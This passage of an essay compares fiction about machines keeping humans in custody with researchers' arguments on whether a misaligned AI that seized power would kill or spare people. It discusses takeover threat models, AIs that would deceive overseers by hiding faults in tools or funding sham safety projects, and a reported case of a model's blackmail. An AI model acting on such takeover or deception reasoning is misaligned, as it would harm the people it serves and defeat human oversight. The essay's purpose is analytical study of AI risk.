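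| *The Matrix* | For power, according to Morpheus | Billions | Live an ordinary life in a simulated 1999 | A few, with the rebels' help | A rebel victory, or a better source of power |
| "Friendship is Optimal" | To satisfy their values | Almost everyone who agrees to upload | Nearly anything that suits them, as ponies | No, since uploading destroys the brain | CelestAI running out of energy |
| *WALL-E* | To carry out an order never to return to Earth | The passengers of one ship, at least | Eat, shop and watch screens | Not until the captain rebels | Someone switching off the autopilot |
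| The Culture | The Minds like having them around | Trillions | Almost anything that doesn't harm others | Yes | The Minds changing their attitude |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Killing them too early would be risky | Nobody, though brain scans and altered creatures remain | Until 2030, enjoy a generous income | No | The machines' need for land, in 2030 |

In most of these works, custody covers everyone alive, or everyone but a few rebels. It is also deliberate, because a machine has decided to keep people or is carrying out an order that has that effect. Both features follow partly from the definition of a machine-custody story.

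The machines in these stories pay close attention to each person, though the definition doesn't require it. There is a humanoid in every house, AM knows its five captives' minds in detail, and CelestAI builds a world around each player's tastes. A machine could instead keep billions of people alive by setting aside a continent and delivering grain, without learning anyone's name. The machines in *The Matrix* come closest to this, since they farm people in bulk, but they still send agents after individuals who start to ask questions.

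### Good-story bias

Films and novels leave out many futures because those futures would make dull stories. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that if fiction shapes our sense of which futures are realistic, we should expect that sense to have a good-story bias. His example of a neglected future was humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to replace it. He thought this might be much more probable than human heroes defeating an invasion of robot warriors, but audiences rarely see it because it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

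Bostrom advised people who suspect the bias to assign more probability to boring futures and less to dramatic ones, but he didn't test whether the bias exists. He called the research on risk perception messy, and the studies he cited had conflicting results on whether people overestimate well-publicised dangers.

Custody is a more promising subject for a writer than sudden extinction. People survive to tell the story, as Ted does for AM's victims, and somebody objects to the arrangement, which creates conflict. The machine can also explain itself to a captive, as when the humanoids tell Underhill why he can't have door knobs or Agent Smith lectures Morpheus about the human race. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss these requirements, but they are a natural extension of his point.

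In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Kanta Dihal calls Asimov's laws of robotics "a storytelling device". Asimov would have had little to write about if the laws had always kept people both safe and free.

Some invented numbers show how much a preference among writers could distort the picture. Suppose that out of 100 possible AI takeovers, 60 would end in sudden extinction, 30 in some patchy or neglected form of survival, and 10 in close custody. Suppose too that writers are twice as likely to choose a given case of patchy survival as a given case of sudden extinction, and twenty times as likely to choose a case of close custody. The share of stories about custody would be

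(10 × 20) ÷ (60 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 10 × 20) = 200 ÷ 320 ≈ 63 percent

A reader who treated the stories as a fair sample would think custody about six times as likely as it is. A future isn't likely just because writers ignore it, since they also ignore many futures that are both dull and impossible.

Bostrom's example of permanent stagnation under a stable world government came from a novel, Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He classed such a future as a "crunch", in which human life goes on but can never reach its potential. He put a badly programmed superintelligence in two other classes, since it might wipe out humanity or might take over and pursue faulty goals in a world where some form of advanced life continues. His classification therefore allows for custody, although his example of good-story bias concerns extinction.

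### Extinction, neglect and uneven survival

A few writers have managed to tell stories about sudden extinction. In Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1950), an automated house goes on cooking breakfast and reading poetry aloud after a nuclear blast has killed the family. With no people left to write about, Bradbury makes the house his main character. *AI 2027* instead spends most of its length on the office politics and arms race before extinction, and describes the killing in one paragraph.

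Survival through neglect is harder to dramatise. Machines might take land and energy for their own use and pay no attention to whoever was left, as people build cities without deciding anything about rats. The survivors would have no captor to plead with and might never learn what the machines were doing. Arkady and Boris Strugatsky's *Roadside Picnic* (1972) comes close to this, with aliens instead of machines. Its characters scavenge dangerous objects left behind by visitors who may not have noticed that anyone lived there.

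Neglect would not necessarily be safe. Consensus-1 doesn't hate anyone, and it leaves people alone until it wants the ground they are standing on.

Survivors could also be unevenly spread, for example if a pandemic missed some islands or if the machines had no use for cold regions. In a forum comment, Mitchell Porter discusses "asymmetric AI risk", in which most but not all people die, and asks which of the standard categories it belongs in. It is not extinction, and the survivors need not be suffering on a vast scale. Films usually make such survivors into a resistance, as in *The Terminator*, so the story becomes about whether they will win.

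In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that this kind of outcome is more plausible than the forecast allows. He accepts the story's timetable for the sake of argument, but points out that people in 2030 would also have powerful technology. A world that can cover the prairies with factories in months could also put air filters and sensors in its buildings. He thinks a biological attack would be extremely dangerous but unlikely to wipe out humanity cleanly.

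In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) conceded part of this. He thought that whatever really happened would be "a lot less... clean", perhaps closer to a messy war, and said he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep things simple and short. He still thought the outlook for humanity would be grim, because the only AIs capable of building the defences would be the misaligned ones. They could fund impressive-looking safety projects and leave out any that would stop them.

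That exchange is unusually direct evidence that storytelling can affect a forecast. The pressure Kokotajlo described led to a neater ending, which left out scattered survivors. Alexander had also rewritten the whole text in an engaging style. Neither fact shows that the forecast is wrong, but both are reasons to put less trust in its claim that no one survives than in the argument leading up to it.

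### Survival as part of a bargain

People might survive because they have something to trade. The third Matrix film, *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), ends this way. Agent Smith has escaped the machines' control and is taking over the Matrix. The machines can't stop him alone, so Neo offers to do it in return for peace. They agree and promise to free the people who want to leave.

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, readers considered a similar deal. GideonF suggested that if there were three misaligned superintelligences, one might seek humanity's help against the others, on better terms than it could get by splitting the universe with them. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not check or enforce the AI's promises, and that it could hide faults in any tools it gave them to do so. Lukas Finnveden agreed that a deal among the AIs wasn't certain, but doubted that humanity would credibly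 offer a large share of the future.

Even an honest bargain might not last. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the same forum, argues that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. The approving creatures in *AI 2027* are an example, since they supply what Agent-4 wants more reliably than people did.

Good-story bias doesn't explain very well why so few of the stories include bargains, since negotiation and betrayal make good drama. A more likely reason is that writers usually give the machines overwhelming power by the time the story begins. People can't withhold anything that the humanoids or CelestAI want, with one exception. CelestAI needs a person's consent before uploading them, and it is very good at getting it.

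### Losing control without a captor

People could also lose control of their future without any machine seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could take over those roles step by step, with no sudden advance in ability and no hostile machine. Each company or government that replaced people would be responding to ordinary competition.

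Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 dollars it raises from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike would ruin it, so its leaders have a strong reason to listen to strikers. If AI-run companies come to provide 95 of every 100 dollars, the same strike threatens only 5 of them. The strikers still have the right to strike, and nobody has overthrown the government, but its leaders have much less reason to give in. Changes in one system can also speed up changes in another, for instance if those companies use their money to influence politicians and news.

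People might then live comfortably on payments from a government that no longer needs them, or those payments might stop. A flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows the second path, from widespread use of AI to the loss of paid work and finally to people who can't afford basic necessities. The paper classifies the danger as coming from many AIs and many events, so fixing any single system wouldn't prevent it. Much of the protection would have to come later, by making sure that people's needs were met.

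This is a debatable case of machine custody. People would live under conditions they couldn't change, but power might lie with companies and governments that ran on AI, not with machines that had decided to keep people alive. Forster's "The Machine Stops", a story about dependence, is the closest example in older fiction, but its Machine uses force on a runaway, and the story ends with a sudden breakdown. *WALL-E* also starts with people who have let a company do everything for them, but then gives the captain a red-eyed villain to fight.

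Slow loss of control is a hard subject for a film because there is no scene in which it happens, but that doesn't make the argument for it correct. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Wars, shortages, elections or public anger might interrupt that progress. Anyone who defends the slow scenario has to explain why people would fail to stop something that took decades, whereas a story in which the machines have already won can skip that question.

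### Where custody falls among the usual hopes and fears

A broader survey of stories about AI suggests that custody doesn't belong to a single theme. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, examined 300 fictional and non-fictional works and grouped what they found into four pairs. In each pair, a hope has a matching fear:

- Immortality, the hope for a much longer life, goes with inhumanity, the fear of losing one's identity.
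- Ease, a life free of work, goes with obsolescence, the fear of becoming redundant.
- Gratification, having AI fulfil one's desires, goes with alienation, the fear that people will no longer need one another.
- Dominance, the use of AI to gain power over others, goes with uprising, the fear that AI will turn against people.

*WALL-E* and "With Folded Hands" are mostly about ease and obsolescence. "Friendship is Optimal" offers immortality and gratification, and readers who find it horrifying tend to mention altered identities and lives spent among made-to-order friends. AM and the machines in *The Matrix* fall under uprising. The survey sorts hopes and fears, not endings, so it doesn't show how many of the 300 works leave people alive under machine rule.

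Cave and Dihal use control to connect each hope about intelligent machines to its corresponding fear. This fits stories of custody well, because a machine may deliver exactly what people hoped for after they have lost the power to refuse it. Aurora is delighted with a machine that does the housework until it won't let her cook. AM keeps its captives from ageing for more than a century, and the only one left desperately wants to die.

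## Do arguments made without the stories expect machines to keep people alive?

Several writers on AI risk have tried to work out what would happen to people after an AI takeover by asking what the machines would want and how many resources they would need to spare people. They disagree about whether anyone would survive. Those who expect survivors mostly think the machines would keep people alive because it would take few resources. The machines in the four main stories, by contrast, go to great trouble over the people they keep.

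### The indifference argument

The best-known argument for expecting human extinction from AI assumes an AI that has no feelings about people. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, set it out in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he quotes an old line of Yudkowsky's, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". The rest of the line is that people are made of atoms the AI can use for something else.

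Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, and living things contain both. The rest of the solar system contains far more, but an indifferent AI would also take the energy in the biosphere if collecting it used less energy than it yielded. If the AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze and everyone would die, even if no machine touched them.

Soares adds as a second reason that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this.

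Both reasons depend on the AI not caring about people at all. Yudkowsky and Soares defend that premise in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can choose how to train an AI but can't predict what it will want, much as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream. On the *Resources for Chapter 5* page of the book's online supplement, they add that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. An AI would therefore keep people flourishing only if it wanted exactly that.

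Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the book has almost no evidence for this premise. Yudkowsky and Soares point to incidents such as Claude's blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human behaviours, and that AI models rarely show them. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares argue through parables, and that one of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. So the main case for extinction also uses fiction, though not stories in which machines keep people alive.

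If AI models end up with roughly human motives, the indifference argument loses its main premise, but that would not make a takeover safe. One reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that a single person who became superintelligent could also be a disaster, because that person would want things other people don't.

### Why a little concern might be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied in the comments on Soares's post. He agreed that an AI might kill people through sheer indifference, but he thought other causes of death were more likely. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach by killing people.

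Most of that gain would come from speed. Building industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI down by about a month. Because the universe is expanding, a month's delay would put some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but only a tiny share of the total.

When keeping people alive would take so few resources, even a faint preference could decide whether an AI does it. Christiano calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting nature, on avoiding harm to strangers they mostly don't care about, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He saw many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it, for better or worse. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent, and thought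 Soares's argument explained poorly why it wasn't 1 percent.

Yudkowsky accepts that sparing people would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, but concludes that it would not spare them. His 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares the sunlight that reaches Earth, about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, to $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. The owner of such a fortune could easily give $77 to anyone who asked, but does not do so.

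### What "slight" concern means

One commenter on a later post about survival pointed out that an AI could care slightly about people and still not give them a slight share of its resources. Some invented scores show why. Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies, and sparing people would cost it a billionth of them, which is one galaxy. Let *v* be the value it places on people surviving. If the AI's score is simply

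number of galaxies + *v*

then it spares people only if *v* is greater than 1. It would have to value all of humanity more than a hundred billion stars. But suppose that each extra galaxy matters less to the AI the more it already has, so that its score is

ln(number of galaxies) + *v*

Giving up one galaxy then costs it

ln(1,000,000,000) − ln(999,999,999) ≈ 0.000000001

and any *v* above a billionth is enough. The second AI spares people for almost nothing, while the first kills them unless it cares about them a great deal.

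Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who wrote the post, replied that he meant concern that leads to small sacrifices however large the universe is. He said that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. His critics doubted that a trained AI would have this kind of concern. One of them thought it would badly hamper a superintelligence and so would be unlikely to last. Whether an AI would have such concern seems to be the main point in dispute, because the smallness of the sacrifice protects people only from machines that reason like the second AI.

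Competition could also make it harder for an AI to spare people. A lone AI loses almost nothing if sparing them delays it by a month, but for an AI at war with an equally strong rival, a few days might decide the outcome. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to get so far ahead that no long fight takes place. A weak AI might also kill people because it can't be sure of beating them otherwise.

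Greenblatt adds that an AI might never get round to keeping people alive. Human organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even when they require few resources, and an AI in the middle of a vast building programme might be no better.

### Sparing people as part of a bargain

The survivors of a takeover would have little to offer the machines, but an AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if someone else would give it something in return. In the simplest version of this argument, the AI's space probes eventually meet aliens who would make that trade.

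A stranger version doesn't require the parties to meet. In acausal trade, two parties who can't communicate each predict what the other would do in return for a favour, and act on that prediction. A civilisation somewhere else that had kept control of its AIs might decide to reward machines that spare their makers. An AI that predicted this would have a reason to spare us.

The AI might also suspect that it was in a simulation run by someone testing how it would treat people. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Suppose the AI saw a one-in-a-million chance of a reward for sparing people, worth a hundredth of all its resources. Its expected gain would be a hundred-millionth of its resources, ten times what it would lose if sparing people used a billionth of them.

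Soares has argued that reasoning of this kind won't save us. Another objection is that the same reasoning applies equally well to buyers who want something else. Some might pay for living people with a world of their own, and others for frozen brain scans or a zoo. A scan would also be the easiest to sell, since a buyer who wanted living people could build them a new home later. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people would consider as bad as death. Nobody knows whether there are any bidders, or who they would be.

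Yudkowsky and Soares themselves consider a bargain the most plausible way for people to go on living. In the supplement, on the page *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they imagine an AI that keeps records of the people it has killed and sells a copy of them to distant aliens, who run digital humans for their own purposes. The people in this alien zoo could debate whether everyone had died. Yudkowsky and Soares don't see this as a happy ending, and they mostly expect a superintelligence to "just kill us". In the comments on his own post, Soares likewise said he wasn't highly confident that people would be denied a small future on an asteroid, in a zoo or around a single star.

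### Greenblatt's numbers

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about 50 percent of people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent. He calls the piece low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

The largest part of his estimate comes from industrial expansion. He puts the chance that AIs have at least a slight motive to spare people, from concern or from a bargain, at about 85 percent, and the chance that a slight motive fails anyway at about 20 percent. This gives

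0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent

which he rounds to 70, for the chance that a slight motive exists and works. Some AIs might have a stronger motive, and others might not want to expand quickly. After allowing for both, he arrives at a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

He adds 5 percent for extinction during the takeover, for example through an engineered pandemic, and 4 percent for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them, bringing the total to 24 percent. In the roughly three-quarters of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, so the overall expected share of people who die is about half.

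These estimates have changed a good deal. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, and he later edited this down to about 20. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he became more pessimistic again and raised the chance that expansion would kill most people to about 35 percent. He made these changes after further thought, not because of new evidence about AI, so a difference of ten or fifteen points between two analysts means little.

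The figures also depend on what counts as death, so two analysts could expect the same future and report different numbers of deaths. Greenblatt counts people as dead if they are changed so much without their informed consent that they become extremely different, for example if an AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. By that standard, the surgery the humanoids perform on Wing IV could count as killing their patients, but uploading someone who consents is not a death, so most of CelestAI's ponies would count as survivors if their consent was informed. If an AI builds an improved copy of humanity, Soares doesn't count that as sparing us.

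### Which of the stories' motives do analysts accept?

Few of these analysts think hatred is likely. Greenblatt considers a desire to kill or harm people "pretty unlikely, but not impossible". Such a desire might come from threats, or from goals an AI picked up because people appeared everywhere in its training. Christiano lists as one possibility among several that AIs might not like humans very much. Neither suggests that machines would naturally resent their makers the way AM does.

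Yudkowsky and Soares argue that being useful to machines, as people are in *The Matrix*, would not give humanity lasting protection, because a superintelligence could get more out of the energy that people consume. Christiano and Greenblatt don't rely on usefulness either. Greenblatt notes only that an AI might avoid killing people for a while to keep human allies.

Protective duty is closer to what the optimists describe, but they expect a much weaker version of it. Unlike the humanoids, an AI with slight concern for people would have other projects, and would do for people whatever it could do using few of its resources. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, keeping people's bodies alive would take less than that, and uploading them might take only a trillionth. An AI that cared only a little might therefore move people into shelters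 while its factories boiled the oceans, or scan them and let their bodies die.

Life in such a place need not be bad. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI that decided to keep humanity could do so as well as the allotted resources allowed, and that people's decisions could still be their own. On Wing IV they were not, but the humanoids interfered because they cared so much about safety. A machine with only a faint interest in people might leave them alone inside their shelter.

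An AI might also guard people to protect itself. In reply to Soares's worry about a second superintelligence, one commenter said that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to each person, and that they could also run what he called a "retirement home". This would take few resources even compared with feeding the person. The police would supervise people as closely as the humanoids do, but to stop them from building a rival. None of the four main stories gives this as the machines' reason for confining people, although an AI could have this reason without loving, hating or needing them.

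Yudkowsky and Soares give the most attention to the last motive, a narrowly wrong goal about people. On the supplement page *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* they suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI gives a millionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". They then list ways this could go wrong, several of which would make good machine-custody stories. The AI might grant any wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might put them in a simulation, where the first to master the environment would become permanent dictators.

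Another argument is that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. People who love nature would still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them.

But Yudkowsky and Soares call these examples, not predictions, and think things will probably never get that far. Their clearest argument concerns an AI that has every human value except a taste for novelty, and so repeats the same best day forever. They think this is implausible because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right would almost surely have known to stop the AI from acting before the work was finished. The same objection applies to Hanna's near success with CelestAI.

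Greenblatt gives little weight to goals about present-day people for a different reason. He thinks an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific. A commenter replied that if tiny motives can save people, other tiny motives matter too. An AI might faintly want to maximise law-abiding behaviour, or to preserve the Earth perfectly, without people on it. Greenblatt answered that keeping people alive elsewhere would still take few resources. That leaves open the possibility that people survive but the AI uses the Earth for something else.

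### What expert surveys measure

None of the larger surveys shows how many experts expect people to survive. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016 and asks them for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a researcher who expects everyone to die can give the same answer as one who expects everyone to live in comfortable captivity.

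AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the average answer to the general question was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. About 10 percent of the invited researchers replied. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from.

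The median of 10 percent is consistent with almost any view about whether people would survive. If we treat it as the chance of a takeover, applying Greenblatt's estimate gives 2.5 points for extinction and 7.5 for disempowered survivors. For someone who thought a takeover would kill everyone 95 percent of the time, those figures would be 9.5 and 0.5. Neither calculation shows what the respondents believed, and machines might ignore some survivors rather than keep them in custody. Respondents may also disagree about whether life in Equestria is "severe" disempowerment, so some who expect it may have left it out of their answers.

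Joining the two outcomes makes sense for measuring how much is at stake, and Bostrom had already done so in his 2002 definition of existential risk. Many people who study the subject think the difference matters little in practice. Greenblatt says it shouldn't much change what anyone does, and Christiano finds the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent. This may be why surveys seldom ask about it. But one commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

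Other surveys set thresholds in deaths or money. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gave more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophe. The experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2026 about AI killing at least 10 percent of the world's population, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports. A takeover by machines like the humanoids, who injure hardly anyone, would not meet a threshold based on deaths.

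A poll of the American public comes closer to separating the outcomes. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 survey in which YouGov asked 1,770 adults two separate questions. Fifty-three percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control. So at least 10 percent, and possibly as many as 47 percent, thought loss of control was likely but destruction was not. But loss of control needn't mean custody, and these respondents weren't experts.

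Individual researchers sometimes say which outcome they mean. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The same week Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Chivers (2026) reported his statement under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, although the quoted words don't mention extinction and Christiano had argued for years that people might well survive a takeover.

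## What have AI researchers and company leaders taken from these stories?

Almost none of the estimates of survival after a takeover are openly based on a story, but stories could still have influenced the people who made them. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk research, Beard and Torres (2024) write that reading speculative fiction early in life has "undoubtedly" been a strong personal influence on many scholars in the field. Both have worked in the field, so they are well placed to notice this, but they don't name the scholars or explain what the influence changed.

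### What AI researchers read

Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at the University of Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard asked twenty UK-based AI researchers about their leisure reading. In *What AI researchers read*, they sort literature's role in AI into six areas: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking, and modelling how technology and society might change together.

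The last two could involve the three effects of a story. Someone who models futures with the help of novels may consider possibilities they would otherwise have missed, and ethical thinking is partly about which futures would be good or bad. The other four are about what people work on, whom they feel they belong with and how they explain their work. A novel could lead someone into AI research without changing any of their estimates of risk.

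Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard describe the interviews as a pilot and combine them with earlier evidence on each area. Twenty people are enough to discover kinds of influence but not to measure how common they are. If ten of twenty randomly chosen researchers reported an influence, the true share among all researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. The interviews also rely on memory. A forty-year-old researcher who credits a book read at twelve may be right, but people who would have enjoyed working on AI anyway probably also enjoyed books about robots. Green and Brock could check for this because they had recorded their students' beliefs beforehand, but nobody has such a record for AI researchers.

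### Good and Vinge

Public statements are a second source of evidence, and some are much older. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. His ultraintelligent machine is roughly what writers now call a superintelligence. It would also be better than people at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and wrote that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

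Good credited fiction with raising a question that his fellow scientists had neglected, but he didn't claim that any story answered it. His view of the danger later changed, and the reason he gave had nothing to do with fiction. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because competition between countries would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over.

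Vernor Vinge was a computer scientist and science fiction novelist. In "The Coming Technological Singularity", an essay he presented at a NASA symposium in 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. After quoting Good's argument, he wrote that human extinction was one possible result but might not be the scariest, and he asked his audience to consider the different ways people treat animals. He also discussed Asimov's laws, and thought that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines.

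Vinge also described how the prospect had affected writers. Those who tried to work out the consequences of technology carefully could once set their strangest inventions millions of years ahead. Increasingly, they found that their extrapolations into the near future led to something they couldn't describe. Vinge had run into the problem himself in the 1960s, when he proposed a story about a human with greatly increased intelligence. John W. Campbell, the editor who had accepted "With Folded Hands", told Vinge that he couldn't write it, and neither could anyone else.

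This is better evidence of influence than a quotation would be, because Vinge describes a change in what he believed. Trying to write a story, not reading one, changed his view of how far anyone could predict the future. His account of the failure appeared in a 1987 collection of his stories. Yudkowsky has written that he read the account as a teenager, agreed at once and knew what he would do with his life.

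### Comfort and lost skills

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, uses "The Machine Stops" and *WALL-E* to illustrate what might go wrong even if people solve the problem of controlling advanced AI. Every generation has had to teach the next how to keep civilisation running, a total effort that Russell puts at about a trillion person-years. If machines can hold the knowledge and do the work, people lose the practical reason to learn, a result he calls enfeeblement.

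Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, wrote "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" (2022) with Mantas Mazeika. They list enfeeblement among eight hazards. People who hand over more and more important tasks to machines, they write, could lose the ability to govern themselves, and they compare this to *WALL-E*. Mentioning the film lets them describe the hazard briefly, as Ellison's title does for Yudkowsky.

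Their argument depends on how people respond when they no longer need a skill, not on either story. The stories do affect how serious the problem looks, but they give different impressions of it. Forster's people die because nobody can repair the Machine, whereas the passengers of the *Axiom* get out of their chairs and start farming. A reader who knows only *WALL-E* might conclude that people could recover lost skills fairly quickly.

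### What company leaders cite

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the title of his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, "Machines of Loving Grace", from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace". Brautigan wrote the poem around the time he was poet in residence at the California Institute of Technology. Its speaker longs for a meadow where mammals and computers live in harmony, then a forest where deer stroll past computers, and finally a world where people no longer have to work, have rejoined nature, and are all watched over by machines. Readers disagree about whether Brautigan meant the poem sincerely.

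The humanoids would have described their own work in much the same words as Brautigan's poem. The poem is too short to show whether it describes machine custody, because Brautigan doesn't mention who set the terms or what would happen to someone who asked the machines to look away.

Amodei's essay doesn't describe such a world either, and its title adds little beyond a mood of benevolence. He expects AI to compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten, with people still in charge, and he wants democracies to stay ahead. He also warns against too "sci-fi" a tone, because it makes claims about AI seem unreal and carries hidden assumptions about which futures are desirable.

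Amodei relies on fiction more heavily near the end, when he discusses *The Player of Games*. In the novel, an empire chooses its ruler through a complicated game in which players' strategies reflect their values, and a man from the Culture beats the emperor. Amodei takes this to illustrate his belief that fairness and cooperation tend to win, even in a contest that ruthless people designed. But the novel can't show that such a win is likely, because Banks decided who won, and he also had a drone blackmail the winner into playing. Amodei gives other grounds for the belief, including the appeal that fairness and cooperation have for most people, and a sceptic would have to answer those.

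His January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" is about the dangers of AI. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact*. He names one section after a line spoken by HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and another after Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which machines have left most people without useful work. He uses these references as labels and makes his arguments in ordinary terms.

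Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also recommended a Banks novel, *Consider Phlebas*, in a 2023 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. He had read it while making the computer game *Theme Park* in the 1990s, and still considered it the best depiction of an optimistic future after human-level AI. The novel's main character, Horza, is fighting to prevent that future.

Elon Musk's borrowings from Banks's Culture novels are the easiest to document. In 2015 he named two of SpaceX's landing platforms after Culture ships. He was using Banks's term "neural lace" for brain implants before he founded Neuralink to develop them, and in 2018 he called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks had described best. At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, he recommended the novels to people who wanted to picture a good future with AI, and said that nobody in them uses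 money.

That month he also told Tesla's shareholders that a criminal could go free if a humanoid robot followed him and stopped him from committing more crimes. This is almost exactly what the Culture does with its murderers, but Musk didn't credit Banks, so it's unclear whether he got the idea from the novels. The idea would also work differently outside them, because Banks's drones belong to a society that people can leave, while a Tesla robot would presumably be controlled by a court, a police force or the company.

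Musk has also repeatedly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20 percent. His admiration for the Culture has evidently shaped his hopes for the future, but hasn't convinced him that they will come true.

None of these leaders cites Williamson or Ellison in their remarks, but one prominent proposal resembles "With Folded Hands". In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He said a mother controlled by her baby was the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. Williamson traced the humanoids to his own mother, who kept him in his crib because she loved him. The baby in Hinton's example also has limited control, since it can get its way by crying but can't decide when to leave the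 crib.

### Did any story change an estimate?

| Person | Work | Brought a possibility to mind? | Changed how likely it seemed? | Changed how good or bad it seemed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Science fiction in general | Probably | No evidence | No evidence |
| Vinge, 1993 | Stories that he and others couldn't write | Yes, by his account | Yes, by making him doubt long-range forecasts | No evidence |
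| Russell, 2019 | "The Machine Stops" and *WALL-E* | Uses them to explain it | No evidence | Uses them to show that comfort can be harmful |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022 | *WALL-E* | Use it to explain it | No evidence | No evidence |
| Hassabis, 2023 | *Consider Phlebas* | Possibly | No evidence | Probably |
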